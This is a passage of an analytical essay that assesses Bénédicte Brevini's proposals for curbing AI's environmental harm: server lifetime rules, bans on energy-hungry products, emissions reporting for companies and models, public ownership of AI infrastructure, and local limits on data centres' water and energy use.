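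These rules do little to keep servers in AI data centres in use for longer. Operators often replace AI chips because newer ones are faster or use less energy, so a supply of spare parts wouldn't stop them. A compulsory minimum lifetime might, but it could increase emissions. An operator might want to replace the five-kilowatt server from the earlier example with one that has the same embodied emissions, 3,000 kg, and does the same work on 30% less electricity. On the dirtier grid, the replacement would save about 3,900 kg a year and make up for its embodied emissions in nine months, while on the cleaner grid it would save about 390 kg a year and take more than seven years.

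A single lifetime rule would therefore help in one place and do harm in the other. Brevini could reply that operators may use the new chips to run more AI instead of saving electricity, and that early replacement adds to mining and e-waste.

### A ban on wasteful products

Brevini's most drastic proposal would ban the production of goods that are "too demanding in data terms" and use too much energy. She places it under green tech literacy programmes, which is odd because such programmes can't ban anything. She doesn't say whether "data" means data used to train a model, collected from users or sent over networks.

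The energy limit is no easier to set. A limit on energy per task would restrict the most capable models first, since Ebert and colleagues report that some reasoning models use 150 to 700 times as much energy as the models they are based on. A limit on a product's total consumption would penalise popular products even if they are efficient. A country that keeps a product off its own market also can't stop another country from making it.

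The EU removes inefficient products from sale, but it first defines a narrow category of product. IEA 4E's *New EU minimum requirements for industrial fans apply from 24 July 2026* describes one such rule, for fans driven by motors of 125 watts to 500 kilowatts. All fans move air, so an inspector can compare how much electricity they need to do it. There is no common unit for a chatbot's different tasks, such as writing a poem and debugging a program. Regulators could set electricity limits for specific tasks, such as summarising a text of a given length, but would have to keep revising them as models changed.

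The AI Act's fines offer a model for the penalty. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act has prohibited ten AI practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but it bans none of them on environmental grounds.

Brevini finds the principle behind her ban in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 she quotes it as stating that where AI systems have a "disproportionate negative impact" on the environment, "they should not be used". She cites UNESCO's press release, but the Recommendation takes the same position. The Recommendation isn't binding. States don't ratify it as they would a treaty, and UNESCO can't fine a government or a company for ignoring it. The sentence she quotes also doesn't specify how much harm is disproportionate, or what the harm should be weighed against. Brevini is disappointed that the AI Act falls short of this standard,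 but strong wording is much easier to agree on when nobody has to enforce it.

### Reporting by companies and for individual models

In 2025 Brevini called a US rule of March 2024 "a more promising development". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, had adopted the rule to make large listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions if these matter to investors. She added that it had "since been repealed", but it hadn't been when she wrote. The SEC suspended it in April 2024, before any company had to comply, while opponents challenged it in court, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it. Even in force, the rule would have served her purposes poorly, because it left out emissions from suppliers and didn't separate AI from a company's other business.

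Ebert and colleagues describe US federal policy since then as deregulation in favour of fossil energy and faster AI development. The states are more active, but none of them regulates the energy use of individual models. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not to disclose energy use. Another California law, passed in 2023, is closer to the SEC rule but goes further by requiring companies with revenues above a billion dollars to report their emissions and, eventually, those of their suppliers. In the EU, an amendment agreed in December 2025 sharply reduced the scope of general sustainability reporting by companies.

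None of the jurisdictions that Ebert and colleagues examine requires developers to publish the energy used for inference. They propose amending the EU's AI Act to require this. Developers would publish yearly totals of energy, carbon and water for each AI system. They would also report the number of queries, how much energy use varies between queries and the share of answers retrieved from storage, so that outsiders could check whether the totals were plausible. Finally, they would disclose the regions where their computers run and whether those computers use the local grid or a private power source.

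Ebert and colleagues would also give users rights that Brevini's proposals don't include. People could opt out of unnecessary generative AI, for example in a search engine, and choose models optimised for lower environmental impact. They would also see an energy rating before signing up for a chatbot, and the paper recommends AI Energy Score as a basis for it. Two of the paper's four authors lead that project, so a regulator should compare it with alternatives before making it official.

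These proposals are far more precise than Brevini's about the use of AI, but narrower in all other respects. Ebert and colleagues leave out a full life-cycle analysis because they want urgent, realistic rules that don't overburden developers. The reports would therefore not cover cobalt mines or e-waste dumps. The proposals also rely on disclosure and user choice, whereas Brevini's ban and zero-emission certificates would restrict what companies may build.

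### What industry says against mandatory reporting

Confidentiality is the most developed objection. DLA Piper notes that the EU's data centre reporting has already caused difficulties because some of the information is commercially sensitive. Developers might also fear that competitors could infer their hardware and software from their energy figures. Ebert and colleagues reply that this is virtually impossible because consumption depends on too many other things, including the model's design, how the system groups queries and the cooling.

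That is convincing for averages and yearly totals. It is less so for the number of queries, from which competitors could learn how popular a product is without any reverse engineering. Ebert and colleagues concede that developers may regard such details as sensitive. A regulator could publish the totals and let independent auditors examine the rest in confidence.

The Commission argues that its rating scheme creates no additional burden because it uses data that operators already report. New rules for individual models would add a burden, but large developers pay for their electricity and can measure it, as Google's study of Gemini prompts showed. Small developers that rent servers depend on figures from their cloud provider, so the duty to measure should probably start with the provider.

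The industry also questions whether the ratings are fair. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes this objection in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography does matter, because a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than an identical one in Stockholm. Grading each data centre against others in a similar climate would be fairer to operators, but it would hide a real advantage of building in the north.

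Rules for data centres could also hurt the EU's competitiveness, because they apply only to buildings inside the EU. An operator can avoid them by building elsewhere and serving European users from there. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for international coordination. Rules for models are harder to escape, because the AI Act covers any company that places a model on the European market, wherever its servers are. So far there is little sign that reporting requirements drive operators away. The Irish Times puts the EU's data centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025 and expects it to reach 28 by 2030. Minimum standards could have a stronger effect, since they might force operators to rebuild existing centres.

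## Public ownership of AI infrastructure and public choice over its uses

Brevini would go further than labels and rules, which would leave AI's infrastructure with the companies that own it now. She told Context that Europe should take the infrastructure from the "digital lords" and make it public. Her model is the BBC. She says Britain protected broadcasting from the market because people considered radio and television too important to leave to it, and she asks why the same shouldn't apply to AI.

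Brevini doesn't explain what taking the infrastructure would involve. A government could buy data centres, force their owners to sell, or build its own. EU law lets member states decide what to own publicly, but they must compensate owners fairly for any property they expropriate. A government that bought or expropriated data centres would get buildings and chips, but newer chips would surpass those within a few years, and the leading models would stay with their American developers. Building a public alternative is therefore more realistic, although the Digital Lords would keep their infrastructure.

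### How far the BBC comparison holds

Brevini's comparison is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of the steps in the argument. The first step would be to claim that a service is important enough that everyone should have it. Parliament would then give a public body a mandate, which in the BBC's case is to inform, educate and entertain. Finally, the body would get protected funding so that it doesn't have to seek profits or please ministers.

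The history is more complicated than Brevini suggests. The BBC began in 1922 as a private company owned by radio manufacturers, who needed programmes on the air so that people would buy their sets. It became a public corporation only in 1927. This partly supports her case, because Britain did replace a private broadcaster with a public one, but the private broadcaster was only four years old and served one country.

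The first step is weaker for AI than for radio. Once a transmitter is running, an extra listener costs the broadcaster nothing, but every chatbot answer uses electricity. Universal access was one of the BBC's great virtues, but for AI it would increase the environmental damage. A finished model is more like a broadcast, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A public body could publish one for everyone, though people would still need computers to run it.

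In a Chatham House essay collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024), Brandon Jackson proposes a public "British AI Corporation" with a charter to strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity. If one of its functions made society less fair, the corporation could charge more for it or switch it off. Jackson's charter doesn't mention the environment, but such a corporation could use the same powers to limit functions that consume too much energy.

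Funding is the biggest problem with the comparison. Jackson wants about £250 million to start the corporation, which would then be funded mainly by income from the use of its products. He points out that the early BBC received a share of the income from every radio set sold, so it had to make programmes people wanted. An AI corporation funded this way would earn more by computing more, whereas Brevini wants less computing.

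A fixed grant or a licence fee would remove that incentive, but governments can reduce both. Brevini's *Public Service Broadcasting Online* (2013) opens with the BBC's announcement that it would cut its online budget by 25% and lose 360 online jobs. In March 2026, the BBC's outgoing director-general was still insisting that a licence fee model is "worth fighting for" (Roseveare, 2026, *Davie*).

National borders are a further difficulty for public AI. Brevini's book, which compares how public broadcasters in Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Denmark moved online, describes public service media policy as largely confined to national territory, but Europeans can already use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. Broadcasters that expanded online also faced EU limits on state aid and complaints from commercial rivals, and a public AI provider competing with Microsoft and Google should expect the same.

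A cheaper option is to pay for useful services and let them run on private servers. British broadcasting policy went through a similar debate. *Changing regimes of regulation* (Lunt, Livingstone and Brevini, 2012) describes how the regulator Ofcom began to define public service broadcasting by its purposes instead of by the institutions that provided it, which made it possible to imagine funding programmes without funding the BBC. But whoever owns the infrastructure keeps some control over the services that run on it. Professor Catherine Johnson said in evidence to a UK Parliament committee that public broadcasters are becoming dependent on infrastructure owned by American technology companies. Her evidence supports Brevini's decision to start with the infrastructure.

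### Would public ownership reduce the damage?

Public ownership does not by itself reduce AI's environmental impact, and the EU's current programme could well increase it. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) report in *European Public AI* that by late 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", which add AI chips to its network of public supercomputers. The largest will have up to 25,000 chips. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each.

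As a rough estimate, five gigafactories would need about 700 megawatts, or roughly 6% of the data centre capacity the EU had in 2025. This assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The EU total would rise by less if public computing replaced private computing, but the programme doesn't require any private data centre to close.

It is also debatable how public the gigafactories would be. A €20 billion fund is expected to cover about a third of each one's cost. Tarkowski and Sieker call AI infrastructure public if everyone can access it on equal terms, it serves public goals and the public controls it. They consider the lack of a public mission the most serious shortcoming of the EU's plan. The European Commission wants the gigafactories to train models "with hundreds of trillions of parameters", and a later strategy adds uses in defence,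 space and self-driving cars.

Tarkowski and Sieker note that many applications in the public interest need much less computing. They also doubt that Europe has enough large AI developers to keep the sites busy, since only Mistral comes close to needing one. They would rather the sites serve many smaller customers, including companies, universities and public bodies, which would stop expensive hardware from standing idle. But a manager who has to keep 100,000 chips busy has a reason to look for new uses, whether or not anyone needs them.

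The debate summary that Brevini co-wrote for d'Haenens and colleagues instead recommends infrastructure that is decentralised, publicly supported and commons-based, meaning that its users share and govern it. The seven co-authors expect this to spread computing power more widely, reduce dependence on "megascale" data centres and give communities more control. They also warn that a decentralised system can exclude people just as a centralised one does, unless marginalised communities help to run it. They don't say how large the sites should be or who would pay for repairs.

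Small data centres can be less efficient than large ones. If a large centre has a PUE of 1.1 and a group of small ones averages 1.5, 10 megawatts of computing would take 11 megawatts in the large centre and 15 in the small ones. The small ones would have to do 27% less computing to use no more power than the large one. Using their waste heat to warm nearby homes or placing them where electricity is cleaner could make up some of the difference.

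The best reply on Brevini's behalf is that the owner decides what gets computed. A commercial operator has little reason to turn away a paying customer, even an oil company looking for new reserves. A public operator could refuse that work, or decide that a slightly better model isn't worth training. If it cut enough computing, it could do less environmental harm than a commercial one, even with less efficient buildings.

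But a public owner would have to choose to limit the environmental damage. Governments own many of the world's largest oil companies, and those companies still drill. In her 2026 article, Brevini borrows a framework from the energy researchers Benjamin Sovacool and Björn-Ola Linnér, which separates "enclosure", the transfer of public assets into private hands, from "encroachment", which is ecological damage. Public ownership would reverse the enclosure but could leave the encroachment unchanged.

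### Who decides which uses are worth it?

Brevini told Context that in a climate crisis "we have to choose the technologies we need". She gave medicine and better diagnoses as examples of worthwhile uses, and using water to turn a resume into a poem as a doubtful one.

The contrast is hard to turn into a rule. The same general-purpose model can discuss symptoms and write verse on the same chips. To allow only the first, an operator would have to inspect what people type, which is a serious intrusion. The savings would also be small. By Google's figures, a million typical text prompts use about 240 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 260 litres of water. Mistral's broader accounting gives 45,000 litres of water for a million answers, which is still little compared with a data centre's daily use. Brevini's test makes more sense for bigger decisions, such as whether to train another model, build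 another data centre or add AI to every web search.

She also doesn't say who "we" are. A parliament could write priorities into a public operator's charter, but it couldn't review thousands of projects. Expert panels could, and scientific supercomputing centres already use them to allocate computing time among researchers. A public AI centre could also ask applicants to estimate their energy use, and reject projects whose expected benefits don't justify it. This would work for research projects but not for millions of people using chatbots.

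Brevini's work on broadcasting offers another model, the "public value test" that Denmark introduced in 2011 for new services from its public broadcaster. An AI version could require a public operator to show that a new feature justified its energy and water use before launching it. The test would cover only the public operator, so users could still get the feature from a private one.

An economist would probably object that nobody needs to choose centrally, because if electricity and water prices reflected the environmental damage, people could decide for themselves whether an AI-generated poem was worth the money. Petersen's *Book review* makes a related prediction, that rising carbon prices will encourage less energy-intensive AI. For everyday chats, setting a price is more practical than having a committee decide, and much less intrusive. But prices favour whoever can pay, so a technology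 company can outbid a village for water.

That is why *Within Bounds*, a civil society statement from the Green Screen Coalition, starts with limits. More than 100 organisations signed it for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. They want governments to impose caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand, and to give schools, hospitals and households priority when energy is scarce. They also want the public interest represented in decisions about what computation is for. Their position is close to Brevini's, but they rank sectors of the economy, which is easier than ranking individual uses of AI, and they don't ask for public ownership.

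Two ideas in Brevini's work could help set such limits, though she doesn't develop either into a procedure. In her interview with The Syllabus, she praises custodianship, which she associates with Aboriginal and Māori communities and describes as living with nature instead of exploiting it. For a data centre, this could mean working out how much water a river can spare before considering who gets it.

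Her 2026 article adds wellbeing economics, drawing on the economist Éloi Laurent. This approach replaces growth as the goal of policy with a balance of planetary health, cooperation and justice. The debate summary calls for AI education to follow the same principle. With wellbeing economics, a panel could ask better questions about a project than how much it adds to national income. Someone would still have to decide how many litres of water a faster diagnosis is worth, and be accountable for that decision.

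### The places that host data centres

Brevini's concern about water is most persuasive at the local level. She told Context that companies often build data centres in areas with constant droughts and floods, where communities can't cope with them. The debate summary says cooling takes about two litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would need 4.8 million litres a day. Actual use varies widely, and some cooling systems use hardly any water but more electricity. A dry region with plenty of solar power might reasonably choose such a system.

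Brevini adds that data centres "don't bring jobs". This is too strong, since building them takes many workers, but a finished one employs few people for the land and electricity it uses. Local people therefore have good reason to ask what they get in return.

*Within Bounds* would give residents a say through participatory impact assessments. These would start well before a project begins, continue afterwards and include affected people who live further away, such as those near a mine. The statement doesn't specify whether residents could veto a project or only comment on it. Unless they had a veto, or the authorities at least had to respond to them, a company could hold the meetings and still build what it had planned.

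Governments have already restricted data centres, mostly because of pressure on electricity supplies. Singapore paused approvals in 2019. It later invited bids for a limited amount of new capacity, judged them partly on energy efficiency and benefits to the economy, and chose four operators in 2023. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand. The generators may burn gas, but the data centres must also cover 80% of their yearly electricity use with new Irish renewables.

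These decisions show that a state can set strict conditions without owning the servers. However, neither country considers whether the servers will be used for medical work or for generating poems. Singapore comes closer to Brevini's idea because it made operators compete for scarce capacity, but it judged them on economic benefit, which is very different from the standard she has in mind.

If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next town instead. Brevini suggested to The Syllabus that a "great coalition of cities" could address environmental problems locally. Companies would find it harder to play cities off against one another if those cities agreed on common conditions for water and energy. The coalition would need to include the places where companies want to build, and some of those are poor enough to welcome almost any investor.

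### Is this radical enough?

Public ownership is a much bolder demand than the ones Petersen called "almost tame" in his review of Brevini's 2021 book. He regards AI as a symptom of an economy that rewards companies for using more energy and materials, and suggests that the book's title could just as well have been about whether the economy is good for the planet.

Taking infrastructure away from some of the world's richest companies is not a tame proposal, but it only partly answers him. A public body can have the same incentives as a private one if its government wants growth above all. The Commission's plan for AI describes a "race for leadership", and a public data centre built to win that race would probably be used as heavily as a private one.

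Brevini told The Syllabus that she "still believes in public service" and that redesigning technology in the public interest would already be a lot of progress. But her first priority is ending fossil fuel extraction. She thinks the technology to do this, including solar and ocean energy, already exists, and that firm decisions at the global level are missing.

This order of priorities, with public ownership second, makes sense. Closing a coal plant cuts the emissions of everything connected to the grid, including private data centres, while nationalising a data centre that keeps buying coal power doesn't cut emissions. But clean electricity wouldn't refill an aquifer or make a cobalt mine safe, so the choice of what to compute would still matter after all the coal plants had closed.
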